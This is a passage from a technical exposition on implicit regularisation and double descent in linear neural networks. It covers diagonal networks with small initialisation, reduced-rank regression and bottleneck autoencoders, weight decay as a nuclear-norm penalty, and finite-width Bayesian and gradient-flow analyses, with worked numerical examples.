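| Samples n | Risk, very large start | Risk, start close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.015 |
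| 900 | 0.19 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | infinite | infinite |
| 1,400 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With a small initialisation, the network has lower risk with 100 samples than with 1,400. Its risk rises more than tenfold between 200 and 900 samples, even though the noise is weak. The preference for sparse solutions moves the best sample size far below the interpolation threshold, but double descent still occurs.

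Fitting the noise exactly raises the risk even at the best sizes. With 100 samples, the risk of 0.009 comes entirely from label noise, since the ℓ1 solution would recover the five coefficients exactly from clean labels. If the five relevant inputs were known, ordinary least squares on them would give a risk of about 0.0005.

### How small the start must be

Woodworth and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 norm of the solution is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum if α is below two bounds. In this example, the stricter bound is exp(−d/(εL)), where L is the smallest ℓ1 norm of any exact fit. With d = 1,000, L close to √5 and ε = 0.1, that bound is about 10⁻¹⁹⁴², too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

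That condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also prove that Q can't be proportional to the ℓ1 norm to within a factor of 1 + ε for all vectors at once unless α is below d^(−1/4 − 1/(8ε)), which is about 0.00003 here. Even this threshold is lower than prediction requires, since α = 0.001 already brings the risk close to its limit.

Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023) give sharper results in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*. Earlier work had bounded the gap between the solution's ℓ1 norm and the minimum, but the bound shrank only like 1/log(1/α). A vector can also have nearly the smallest norm and still be far from every vector that attains the minimum. Wind and colleagues bound the distance to a particular minimum-ℓ1-norm solution and show that, for a given data matrix, it shrinks at least as fast as a power of α.

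Both the exponent and the constant in their bound depend on the data, and they prove that no universal values exist. The two-coefficient example shows why, since the α required becomes smaller as the two inputs get closer to being interchangeable. With x = (1, 2), the unwanted coefficient β₁ is close to α when α is small, so α = 0.01 reduces it to about 0.01. If x = (1, 1.1) and y = 1.1, the sparse solution is still (0, 1), but β₁ shrinks only like α^0.18, so reducing it to 0.01 takes an α of about 10⁻¹¹.

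If two features are interchangeable, as with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, every split of the coefficient between them has the same ℓ1 norm. Wind and colleagues show that a two-layer network then converges to the solution with the highest entropy, here (0.5, 0.5). So when several solutions tie for the smallest ℓ1 norm, a small initialisation doesn't lead to the sparsest one.

### The cost in training time

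The origin is a saddle point, and Woodworth and colleagues warn that training is likely to take longer to escape it when α is smaller. They see a tension between prediction and optimisation, and suggest using the largest α at which the network still predicts well.

For two layers, the training equation implies that training time grows fairly slowly as α decreases. With a constant gradient of 1, a coefficient takes about ½ ln(1/α) to reach 1, which is 2.3 for α = 0.01 and 12.7 for α = 10⁻¹¹. With a third diagonal layer, the distance to the ℓ1 solution becomes proportional to α³, according to Wind and colleagues, though still with a constant that depends on the data. But the time to leave the origin becomes about 1/(3α), which at α = 0.001 is about 330, compared with 3.5 for two layers.

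### Stochastic gradients and step size

These results all assume gradient flow on the full dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time and takes steps of finite size. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that in high dimensions the risk under SGD follows a deterministic curve, even when the steps are not small. For the signed form started at α = 1, they also analysed a continuous-time equation that closely tracks SGD. With small enough fixed steps, the risk under this equation falls to zero exponentially fast, with high probability.

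Their main example has noiseless labels and draws a new sample at every step, so there is no limited dataset that different solutions could fit exactly. The result describes how fast the network learns and doesn't show how SGD would change the risks in the tables above. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues cite earlier theory for sparse regression with diagonal networks, in which large steps improve SGD's solution but harm that of full gradient descent. The step size is therefore part of the implicit regularisation, and its effect depends on whether the gradients are noisy.

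*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) reports that noise in the labels during training also moves a two-layer linear network from the kernel regime to the rich one, and attributes the change to oscillations in the second layer.

### What the diagonal form assumes

A diagonal network is biased toward solutions that are sparse in the input coordinates, so choosing this architecture in effect means choosing the basis in which solutions will be sparse. A network with a fully connected first layer has no such bias, because W can absorb any rotation of the inputs.

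The diagonal network's advantage depends heavily on the target being sparse in the input coordinates. Suppose we rotate the sparse target at random, so that it still depends on only five directions of the input but these no longer line up with the coordinates. With 100 samples, the minimum-norm solution still has a risk of 0.90, but the risk of the diagonal network with a tiny initialisation rises from 0.009 to about 1.2, which is worse than predicting zero.

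Other architectures can favour sparsity in other coordinates. Yun and colleagues describe a family of linear networks in which the architecture defines a transformation of the inputs, and the regulariser interpolates between weighted ℓ1 and Euclidean norms in the transformed coordinates. Vardi reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the input, are biased in classification towards predictors with few frequencies. Even a fully connected linear network can favour low rank when it has several outputs, and low rank is a kind of sparsity that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

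## Hidden layers narrower than the output

When both layers are trained, the width of the hidden layer doesn't limit what a network with one output can represent. A network with p outputs has a p × h second-layer matrix A and computes Mx, where M = AW. The rank of M is at most h, so a narrow hidden layer limits which linear maps the network can represent, however long training lasts.

A p × d matrix of rank h has h(d + p − h) free parameters. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, an unrestricted linear map has 5,000 free parameters, and a hidden layer of width 5 reduces this to 725. All 50 outputs must then be linear combinations of the same five features. A hidden layer of width 50 or more does not limit the map's rank.

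### Reduced-rank regression

Let Y be the n × p matrix of labels. Minimising the squared error over networks of width h is the same as choosing M to

minimise ‖Y − XMᵀ‖² subject to rank(M) ≤ h,

which statisticians call reduced-rank regression. It has an explicit solution in two steps. First fit every output by ordinary least squares, and call the fitted values Ŷ. For any M, the error is the sum of ‖Y − Ŷ‖², which M cannot change, and ‖Ŷ − XMᵀ‖². The second part is smallest when XMᵀ is the rank-h matrix closest to Ŷ, which keeps the h largest singular values of Ŷ and drops the rest. When d ≥ n and the training inputs are linearly independent, Ŷ equals Y, so the truncation applies to the labels themselves.

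The loss is not convex in A and W, but under mild conditions every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle point, so training has no suboptimal local minima to get stuck in. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) shows this with and without a penalty on the squared entries of M.

### Learning one direction at a time

Small starting weights can produce something close to a rank limit even in a wide network, if training stops early. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) shows when this happens. The matrix XᵀY/n measures how the inputs and labels vary together, and each of its singular values sᵢ belongs to a pair of directions, one input and one output. If the inputs have variance vᵢ along the input direction, full training gives that pair a strength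 of sᵢ/vᵢ in M.

In a one-layer model started at zero, each direction approaches its final strength at a rate that depends only on vᵢ. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with variance 1), this rate is the same for all directions. In the two-layer network, each strength follows a logistic equation like the one for the one-dimensional network, and while it is small it grows by a factor of e every 1/(2sᵢ) units of time. A direction with a larger sᵢ therefore finishes growing long before one with a smaller sᵢ has visibly started.

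Gidel and colleagues illustrate this with whitened inputs and singular values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If both layers start at strength 0.001 in every direction, the three directions are half learned at times 58, 461 and 3,454. In the one-layer model, all three are half learned at time 0.69. By time 200, the two-layer network has learned the first direction in full and less than 1% of each of the others, so stopping then gives nearly the rank-one solution.

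Gidel and colleagues make this exact by letting the starting strength e^(−δ) of each layer shrink to zero and measuring time in units of δ. In this limit, direction i jumps from zero to its final strength at time 1/sᵢ, and the rank of M stays constant between jumps. They also prove a version for gradient descent with finite steps. The step size does not have to shrink as training gets longer, but it must be small compared with the gaps between neighbouring singular values. For singular values of 1 and 0.99, it must be below about 0.005.

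They state that the network between the kth and (k + 1)th jumps is the solution of rank-k regression. This is true only if training and regression choose the same k directions. Training learns directions in order of sᵢ, while reduced-rank regression ranks them by sᵢ²/vᵢ, the amount by which each reduces the error. The two orders agree for whitened inputs and for autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their inputs, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose one direction has s = 2 and v = 4 and another has s = 1.5 and v = 1. Training learns the first direction first, but the best rank-one fit uses the second, because it reduces the error by 2.25 and the first reduces it by only 1.

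### How realistic the assumptions are

The result assumes that the input directions picked out by XᵀY are nearly uncorrelated in the inputs. This assumption is weaker than the assumption of whitened inputs in earlier work, and it holds exactly for linear autoencoders. Gidel and colleagues measured how much three image datasets violate each assumption, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Violation of their assumption | Violation of whitening |
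|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.030 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.17 | 0.70 |

They describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 25 for the first two datasets and 4 for the third. A small violation is also not enough for the limit theorem, which requires the leftover correlations to shrink like e^(−δ² ln δ), or about 10⁻⁴⁰ for a starting strength of 0.001. Real data come nowhere near this, so for them the theorem can only suggest what may happen, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

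The starting weights must also align with the singular vectors of XᵀY, so choosing them generally requires looking at the data first. For an autoencoder, starting both layers at a small multiple of the identity matrix is enough.

Their main experiment trained a linear autoencoder on 1,000 synthetic samples in 20 dimensions, generated from five underlying components plus very weak noise. The sum of the singular values of M rose in distinct steps, one per component, in the two-layer network, but smoothly in the one-layer network. They also report that the two-layer path came closer to the true structure of the data, but they measured this by the distance between M and the noiseless covariance matrix, not by the risk. Stopping early lowers the risk if the directions that training has not reached contain mostly noise, but raises it if they contain signal.

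### Low rank in the hidden layer

Varre and colleagues do not need aligned starting weights when the inputs are whitened. Their network has no bottleneck and starts as described earlier, with its second layer at zero and a perpendicular first layer of scale γ. As γ shrinks, the singular values of M again switch on one at a time, the largest first.

As with one output, γ affects only how the two layers divide the minimum-norm solution M between them. Among all pairs of layers that fit the data exactly, training reaches one that minimises

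½‖A‖² + ½‖W‖² − γ log det(WᵀW).

The determinant is the product of the squared singular values of W, so the last term favours a W with no small singular values. A large γ keeps W at full rank. When γ is small, the squared-weight term dominates, and W is close to zero along directions that the outputs do not use.

If sᵢ now stands for the singular values of M, the first p singular values of W end at √(γ + √(sᵢ² + γ²)) and the rest at √(2γ). For example, suppose there are two outputs and M has singular values 1 and 0.5. With γ = 0.0001, the first two singular values of W end at 1.00 and 0.71, and the rest at 0.01. With γ = 1, the first two end at 1.55 and 1.46, and the rest at 1.41. Varre and colleagues trained a network with 10 inputs, 3 outputs and 200 hidden units on 5 samples. When the starting weights were small, only three singular values of W became large. The same happened with small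 Gaussian starting weights, which satisfy their condition only approximately.

Label noise can produce low rank even when the initial weights are not small. In an experiment with one output, ordinary gradient descent increased one singular value of W and left the others at their initial values. Adding fresh noise to the labels during training made the others decay.

None of this lowers the rank of M itself once the fit is exact. Every exact fit is the minimum-norm solution plus a part outside the span of the inputs, and removing that part cannot increase any singular value. The minimum-norm solution therefore has the smallest sum of singular values of any exact fit. A preference for low rank can change the predictions only if training stops early, a penalty prevents an exact fit, or the hidden layer is too narrow.

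### Weight decay as a penalty on singular values

Weight decay adds (μ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖W‖²) to the loss. It looks like an ordinary ridge penalty, but its effect on M is different, as a short argument in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) makes clear. Write M = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values and U and V hold the singular directions. The sum of the singular values is the trace of UᵀAWV, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

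Σsᵢ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖W‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖W‖²).

So every way of splitting M into two layers has a weight-decay penalty of at least μΣsᵢ. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that the split A = U√S and W = √S Vᵀ, which is balanced in the sense used earlier, attains this minimum. Training with weight decay on both layers therefore has the same minimum as fitting M directly with the penalty μΣsᵢ, where Σsᵢ is the nuclear norm of M. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) states this equivalence as a theorem. If h is less than the rank of the penalised fit, the rank cap also applies.

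Weight decay on the two layers and a ridge penalty on M are simplest to compare with whitened inputs. Suppose the least-squares solution has singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, and the penalty strength is 0.5. Weight decay subtracts 0.5 from each singular value, stopping at zero, which leaves 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The ridge penalty divides each by 1.5, which leaves 2, 0.67 and 0.13, so the rank does not fall. With one output, M is the vector β and its only singular value is ‖β‖, so weight decay penalises ‖β‖ instead of ‖β‖².

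*Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that the inequality stayed tight throughout training in ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, after its layers were replaced with products of narrower ones. This held for various ranks and starting weights, although the inequality could have been loose, since nothing forces the layers to be balanced during training. But penalising the squared size of the product gave better models than weight decay, so favouring low rank was not an advantage in this network.

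### Denoising through a bottleneck

Ham and colleagues calculated the risk of a trained narrow layer in a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover clean inputs from noisy copies. There are d outputs, and the hidden layer is much narrower than the number of samples, with h ≪ n < d. Let X be the clean data and E the noise added to it. Training minimises

‖X − (X + E)Mᵀ‖²/n + λ‖M‖²

over M = AW, and λ then goes to zero. The penalty applies to the product, so it selects the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

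That solution is Mᵀ = (X + E)†X_h, where † denotes the pseudoinverse and X_h is the best rank-h approximation of the clean data. The bottleneck reduces the targets to rank h, and the network fits these reduced targets exactly by minimum-norm regression on the noisy inputs.

The theory assumes that the clean data lie in a subspace of low dimension q, with d ≥ n + q, and that test inputs lie in the same subspace. The noise is Gaussian with variance η²/d per coordinate, so a noise vector has squared length of about η². Let θᵢ be the squared ith singular value of X divided by η², and mᵢ the average squared size of clean test inputs along the ith direction. If training and test noise are equally strong and h is at most q, the risk is approximately

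Σ_{i≤h} mᵢ/(1 + θᵢ)² + Σ_{i>h} mᵢ + [η²/(d − n)] Σ_{i≤h} θᵢ/(1 + θᵢ).

Ham and colleagues call the first two sums the bias and the last one the variance. The bias is the error the network would make on clean test inputs. It includes all the signal in directions that the bottleneck leaves out, plus a remainder from directions that the network keeps but shrinks. The variance is the test noise that M lets through, not the scatter of predictors around their average. In an appendix, they define bias as whatever part of the error falls with h and variance as whatever part rises, which makes a trade-off true by definition. The formula is still informative because it determines whether the fall or the rise is larger.

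### The best bottleneck width

If test inputs are distributed like the training inputs, then mᵢ = η²θᵢ/n, and the formula yields a simple test. Letting direction i through the bottleneck lowers the risk when

(1 + θᵢ) − 1/(1 + θᵢ) > n/(d − n).

Only the stronger directions pass the test, which gets harder as n approaches d. The example below uses clean data with five directions, whose values of θ are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Risks are given as fractions of the risk from always predicting zero.

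| Width h | Bias | Risk, d/n = 1.2 | Risk, d/n = 1.5 | Risk, d/n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 5 or more | 0.06 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The risk is lowest at width 1, 3 or 5, depending on d/n. As the width grows, the risk follows the textbook U-shaped curve, or only its falling half when d is much larger than n. The targets contribute no further directions beyond width 5, so the risk stays constant and there is no second descent.

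The peak at n = d remains with a bottleneck. The factor 1/(d − n) multiplies the variance at every width, even when h is less than q and the network cannot fit the clean data exactly. Ham and colleagues contrast this with principal component regression, which first reduces the inputs to their strongest directions and so discards the small singular values that cause the peak. The bottleneck instead truncates the outputs and leaves the noisy inputs unchanged.

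At a fixed width, a larger d lowers the variance without raising the bias. They present this as the modern, overparameterised side of the same formula. Part of the gain comes from the task getting easier as d grows. The total noise stays at η², so less of it falls inside the q-dimensional subspace that contains the signal.

### Adding a skip connection

A skip connection adds the noisy input directly to the output, so the network computes (M + I)(x + e) for a clean input x with noise e. To return x, the trained part M must now output −e, so it learns to predict the noise, as the networks in many image generators do.

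This greatly reduces the variance near n = d. The part that diverges is multiplied by roughly q/d if the noise is weak and the network would otherwise pass all h directions. M becomes large when its targets overlap with directions in which the noisy training data barely vary. Clean data overlap with those directions by chance, but the strongest noise directions are close to the ones in which the noisy data vary most, so they hardly overlap with the low-variance directions. Ham and colleagues prove this difference in overlap for a simplified model with clean data of rank one.

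The drawback of the skip connection is a large new bias of about η²(1 − h/d). The connection passes on all the noise, and a matrix of rank h can cancel it in only h of d directions. Ham and colleagues used d = 3,072, q = 100 and h = 50 in their experiments, for which the theory covers up to 2,972 samples. In that range, the variance without a skip connection is at most 0.5η², while the new bias is 0.98η². The skip connection can therefore lower the total risk there only if the bottleneck alone would lose a lot of signal. They acknowledge the large bias and suggest that a four-layer network, with the skip connection between its middle layers, would avoid it.

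The formulas were checked on CIFAR-10 images, reduced to their 100 strongest directions, by varying the number of training images and testing on 4,500 others. The measured errors agreed closely with the theory, although each came from a single draw of the noise. The experiments also compared the global minimum, which keeps directions 1 to 50, with saddle points that keep directions 11 to 60 or 31 to 80. The choice of solution mattered considerably without a skip connection and very little with one.

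### Why no peak appears at h = n

With a frozen random first layer, the risk peaks when the width h equals the number of samples n, as it did at 200 hidden units in Bach's simulation. At that width, the network needs very large second-layer weights to fit the labels. A trained narrow layer has no such peak. In reduced-rank regression with d > n, each extra hidden unit adds the next singular direction of the labels to the fit. This increases the squared norm of M, but never beyond that of the minimum-norm solution to one-layer regression. The network reaches that solution when h equals the rank of Y, the smallest width at which it fits every label exactly.

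## Finite width when both layers learn from random weights

The risk peaks at h = n when the first layer is random and frozen, while width is irrelevant when the first layer is trained from zero. Most real networks fit neither description, because both layers learn from random starting weights of ordinary size.

The network has one output and is trained on fewer samples than it has input dimensions (n < d). The entries of W start as independent Gaussian draws with variance 1/d, and those of a with variance ω²/h. The coefficient vector β therefore starts with an average squared length of ω² at every width.

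As before, b is the minimum-norm solution, and W₀ and W₁ are the parts of W that act inside and outside the span of the training inputs. W₁ keeps its starting values and does not influence a, so after an exact fit the stray coefficients W₁ᵀa are a random mixture of the original Gaussian weights. Write m for the final squared length of a. For isotropic inputs, the risk is on average

r²(1 − n/d) + σ²/(d/n − 1) + m(1 − n/d).

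The first two terms are the risk of the minimum-norm solution and do not depend on width. So width can matter only through m.

### Conditioning random weights on the data

The exact results for m come from a Bayesian version of learning that involves no training. The prior is the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights, and the posterior is that prior restricted to weights that fit every label exactly. A "learned" network is one random draw from the posterior. The risk formula above still holds, because the condition W₀ᵀa = b places no constraint on W₁.

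Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this problem in the proportional limit by integrating out the weights one layer at a time. With one hidden layer, there is a shorter route. For a given a, the entries of β are independent Gaussians with variance m/d. Two factors then determine how probable each value of m is. The prior on the h entries of a contributes m^(h/2) exp(−hm/2ω²), and the probability of the n coefficients in b contributes m^(−n/2) exp(−d‖b‖²/2m). In a large network the product has a sharp peak, and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

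1 − m/ω² = (n/h)(1 − ν/m), where ν = d‖b‖²/n.

This is Li and Sompolinsky's self-consistency equation in different notation. Here ν is an estimate of the squared length of β*. It equals the squared length of b multiplied by d/n, to correct for b lying in only n of the d input directions. With isotropic inputs, ν = r² + σ²/(1 − n/d), which is slightly too large because b also fits the noise.

Li and Sompolinsky state the result in terms of the kernel, which is the covariance between the network's outputs at two inputs x and x′. In an infinitely wide network, m always equals ω² and the kernel is ω²xᵀx′/d. At finite width, conditioning on the data multiplies this kernel by the single number m/ω².

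Take the usual example, with d/n = 2, r² = 1 and σ² = 1/16, so that ν = 1.125. For h = 4n and ω² = 1/4, the equation is

1 − 4m = ¼(1 − 1.125/m),

or 16m² − 3m − 1.125 = 0, and its positive solution is m = 0.375. The hidden layer has multiplied the kernel by 1.5. The risk is 0.56 + 0.375/2 = 0.75, compared with 0.69 at infinite width.

The solution lies between ν and ω². It is close to ν in very narrow networks and moves steadily towards ω² as the width grows. More width therefore lowers the error if ω² is below ν and raises it if ω² is above ν, with no peak in either case. Li and Sompolinsky confirmed both cases in simulations, on inputs clustered around the training examples.

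Networks with h < n can fit the labels only if the first layer adapts to them, but m still varies smoothly through h = n. The average inverse of the hidden layer's kernel matrix does diverge as h falls to n. With a frozen first layer, this divergence makes the second-layer weight vector a very long and the risk very high. When both layers learn, such long vectors are extremely improbable under the posterior, so in nearly all draws the first layer lets a second layer of moderate length fit the labels.

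With several outputs, the single factor becomes a matrix, and each of its modes follows its own equation of the same form. The total error need not be monotonic in width, because the error from one mode may fall as width increases while the error from another rises.

### A single draw and the average of many

The posterior is symmetric in the sign of the stray coefficients, so the average predictor is the minimum-norm solution. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, proved this for every width, depth and training set with n ≤ d. Width changes only how far individual draws scatter around b. In the example, a single draw at h = 4n has risk 0.75, but the average of many draws has risk 0.56 at any width.

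This changes if the network need not fit the labels exactly. Li and Sompolinsky use a temperature T to represent how much training error is allowed. The average predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty of Td/m on ‖β‖², so the width also affects the predictor, through m. In their example with random labels, the best temperature was zero when n/d was 0.1 or 0.25, but positive when n/d was 0.75 or more.

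### Random and learned features compared

In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) examined what learning the first layer adds by comparing the full posterior with one in which W stays frozen and only a is drawn conditional on the data. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. For two layers, their results agree with Li and Sompolinsky's equation and with numerical sampling at d = 100.

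The table gives the risk of a single draw in the running example, for a small and a large starting scale.

| h/n | W frozen, ω² = 1/4 | Both learned, ω² = 1/4 | W frozen, ω² = 4 | Both learned, ω² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 6.06 | 0.84 | 6.06 | 1.57 |
| 1.1 | 6.20 | 0.82 | 6.37 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
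| 4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| infinite | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

Only the frozen network's risk peaks as width varies. Its risk also peaks as the number of samples grows, where n reaches the smaller of h and d. When both layers learn, the only peak is at n = d, and it requires label noise. The spread of predictors across random initial weights vanishes at that peak, roughly as √(1 − n/d), so the whole divergence comes from the average predictor.

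The best width also differs. When both layers learn, it is always one of the two extremes. For a frozen layer wider than n, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues find an intermediate optimum if ω² > ν, which for one hidden layer is

h = nω/(ω − √ν).

With ω² = 4, this is about 2.1n, where the risk is 2.12. That is only a local minimum, since the frozen network with n/2 units has a lower risk of 1.56.

At large widths, learning the first layer makes very little difference. To first order in n/h, both networks differ from the infinitely wide one by the same amount,

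(1 − n/d)(ν − ω²)(n/h),

and the gap between them is of order (n/h)². At h = 100n and ω² = 1/4, finite width adds 0.0044 to the risk of the frozen network and 0.0042 to that of the learned one. A theory that includes only the first correction to infinite width therefore cannot detect, from the error alone, whether the network has learned any features. Above the threshold, learning both layers always gives the lower risk. Below it there are exceptions, such as h = n/10 with ω² = 4, where the draws from the full posterior scatter more than the frozen network errs.

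### Depth, width and sample size together

Hanin and Zlokapa obtained the exact posterior at finite size for any number of hidden layers, in terms of special functions called Meijer G-functions. Suppose there are L hidden layers of width h, the prior is scaled so that ω² = 1, and n and L are both large but much smaller than h. The posterior then depends on the architecture and sample size only through the combination

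λ = Ln/h,

which they call the effective depth. In the notation used here, m = ν/(1 + t), where t solves (1 + t)e^(λt) = ν.

For example, if ν = 4, m is 1 at λ = 0, 2.22 at λ = 1 and 3.55 at λ = 10. Doubling the number of layers has the same effect on m as doubling the number of samples at fixed ν, and doubling the width cancels either change. A hundred samples and a hundred layers of width 10,000 give λ = 1, so a network can be far wider than its number of samples and still behave quite differently from an infinitely wide one.

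As λ grows, m approaches ν, which is also the value that maximises the evidence, the probability that the prior assigns to the observed labels. A shallow network reaches this value only with ω² tuned to the data, whereas a very deep one reaches it with ω² = 1. Hanin and Zlokapa call this result optimal extrapolation and present it as a principled reason to prefer depth.

But "optimal" here refers to the evidence, not the risk. With m = ν, the stray coefficients have about the right length but a random direction. In the running example, a single draw then has a risk of 1.13, which is worse than predicting zero, while a small ω² and a wide layer bring the risk close to 0.56. The higher value of m is useful for making the scatter of the draws reflect the real uncertainty about β*, but not for getting accurate predictions from one network.

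They also derive double descent in sample size for this posterior, with the error diverging at n = d. For r² = 1, the noiseless part of their formula is d/n − n/d, which is too large because it gives b the full length of β*. The correct value is 2(1 − n/d), which agrees with Zavatone-Veth and colleagues. The correction does not affect the peak, which comes from the noise term σ²/(1 − n/d).

### Gradient flow from the same weights

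Hanin and Zlokapa leave gradient descent to future work, and it isn't guaranteed to end at a typical draw from the posterior. But if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, the risk has the same three terms as it does for the posterior, and only the value of m can differ. Averaging over random starts again gives the minimum-norm solution.

A short calculation shows that gradient flow produces no peak in width either. It preserves WWᵀ − aaᵀ, and since W₁ is constant, it preserves W₀W₀ᵀ − aaᵀ as well. Multiply this matrix on both sides by the final a, and use W₀ᵀa = b at the end of training:

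‖b‖² − m² = ‖W₀(0)ᵀa‖² − (a(0)ᵀa)².

The right-hand side is at least −m(0)m, where m(0) is the squared length of a at the start. So m² ≤ ‖b‖² + m(0)m, or

m ≤ ½[m(0) + √(m(0)² + 4‖b‖²)].

The width does not appear in this bound. In the running example with m(0) = 1/4, the average risk cannot exceed 1.01 at any width, including h = n. Different learning rates for the two layers change the constant in front of ‖b‖² but not the conclusion.

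The exact value of m is easy to find at the two extremes of width. As h/d goes to infinity, a tiny change in each entry of a is enough to fit the data, so m stays at ω². Gradient flow and the posterior then agree completely. For a single hidden unit that starts with m(0) = ω², the preserved quantity gives m(m − ω² + n/d) = ‖b‖², while the posterior has m close to ν. The risks are:

| Width | Posterior draw, ω² = 1/4 | Gradient flow, ω² = 1/4 | Posterior draw, ω² = 4 | Gradient flow, ω² = 4 |
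|---|---|---|---|---|
| one unit | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 2.39 |
| infinite | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

In both cases the wide network has the lower risk if the starting scale is small and the higher risk if it is large. Li and Sompolinsky report the same qualitative agreement for gradient descent stopped early. But the size of the effect can differ greatly between the posterior and gradient flow. With ω² = 4, the posterior reduces m in a narrow network from 4 to about 1.1, because settings with a shorter a are much more probable. Gradient flow instead stops at the first exact fit it reaches, where m is still 3.7.

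In networks with an activation function, multiplying the kernel by one number is only an approximation. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares a theory of this kind with posterior sampling across several architectures and datasets, and finds it most accurate when n/h is at most about 1.

### The whole training path

The calculation above covers only the end of training. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses dynamical mean-field theory to describe how the network changes throughout training, for any number of layers and with n, d and h all comparable. In the limit of large n, d and h, each coordinate of the error vector β* − β evolves as an independent sample of the same random process. Two kinds of statistics describe this process: correlations between different training times, and responses,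 which measure how much a small disturbance at one step changes the network at a later step. Together they satisfy a closed set of equations that a computer can solve step by step.

Because the network is linear, one can exchange the sums over samples and over hidden units. The theory then only has to follow averages over the training set, not every sample separately, and it can keep effects of order n/h that disappear if the width goes to infinity first.

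The test error at each step is a sum of three terms, plus label noise:

- a bias, which is the error left after averaging over both starting weights and datasets;
- a variance due to limited width, with a prefactor d/(hγ²);
- a variance due to limited data, with a prefactor d/n.

The output is divided by the constant γ, which sets how strongly the hidden features change during training. The separation is incomplete because the response functions in all three terms also depend on n and h. Finite width and finite data therefore slow or distort learning even for the average predictor.

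The effect of width depends on how γ scales with it. In the neural tangent parametrisation, γ shrinks like 1/√h, so wider networks are closer to the kernel regime. They can then train more slowly, and the best learning rate rises with width. In the mean-field parametrisation, γ stays constant, wider networks converge faster, and the best learning rate hardly changes. A complete description of an experiment that varies width therefore includes how the weights and learning rates scale.

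Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the theory with simulations, mainly of networks with four hidden layers. When gradient descent reused the same samples at every step, the networks fit smaller datasets faster, and a gap between training and test error grew gradually. After long training, the test error was no longer monotonic in the number of samples. With fresh samples at every step, the test error fell steadily as width and batch size increased.

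They also studied inputs whose variances fall off as a power law. For targets that are hard to learn, feature learning makes the error of a very wide network fall faster, for instance like t^(−0.67) instead of t^(−0.5). The error of a finite-width network eventually falls more slowly than this. The theory for such data is approximate, but it starts to be accurate at widths and batch sizes of about 16.

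The limit keeps the number of training steps fixed while the network and dataset grow, and the equations require heavy computation for long runs. It is therefore best suited to the early and middle parts of training. The posterior does not cover these stages because it describes only networks that have already fitted the data or reached equilibrium.

### Features after one gradient step

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, make the first of these changes explicit. They take one gradient step of size η in the mean-field parametrisation and let the width go to infinity with the dataset fixed. Let K = XXᵀ/d be the kernel matrix of the inputs. Before the step, the first hidden layer has the same kernel. After it, the kernel is

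K + (η²/n²)KyyᵀK.

The added matrix has rank one and depends on the labels. In deeper networks the same matrix appears in every hidden layer, multiplied by ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6 in layer ℓ, which is 385 in the tenth layer. Li and Sompolinsky found a similar dependence on the labels in the posterior, where the average hidden kernel keeps its prior form except for a correction of order 1/h. This correction is proportional to yyᵀ when there is one output.

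Bhandarkar and Hanin test whether the new features are useful by fitting ridge regression to them. The resulting predictor is exactly the ordinary ridge predictor multiplied by a constant c ≥ 1. Without a penalty, c = 1 and the step has no effect, because the added feature lies in the span of the training inputs and the minimum-norm fit is still b. With a penalty, c partly reverses the shrinkage, which lowers the bias but amplifies the noise. In a two-layer network, c differs noticeably from 1 only if η² is at least comparable to d.

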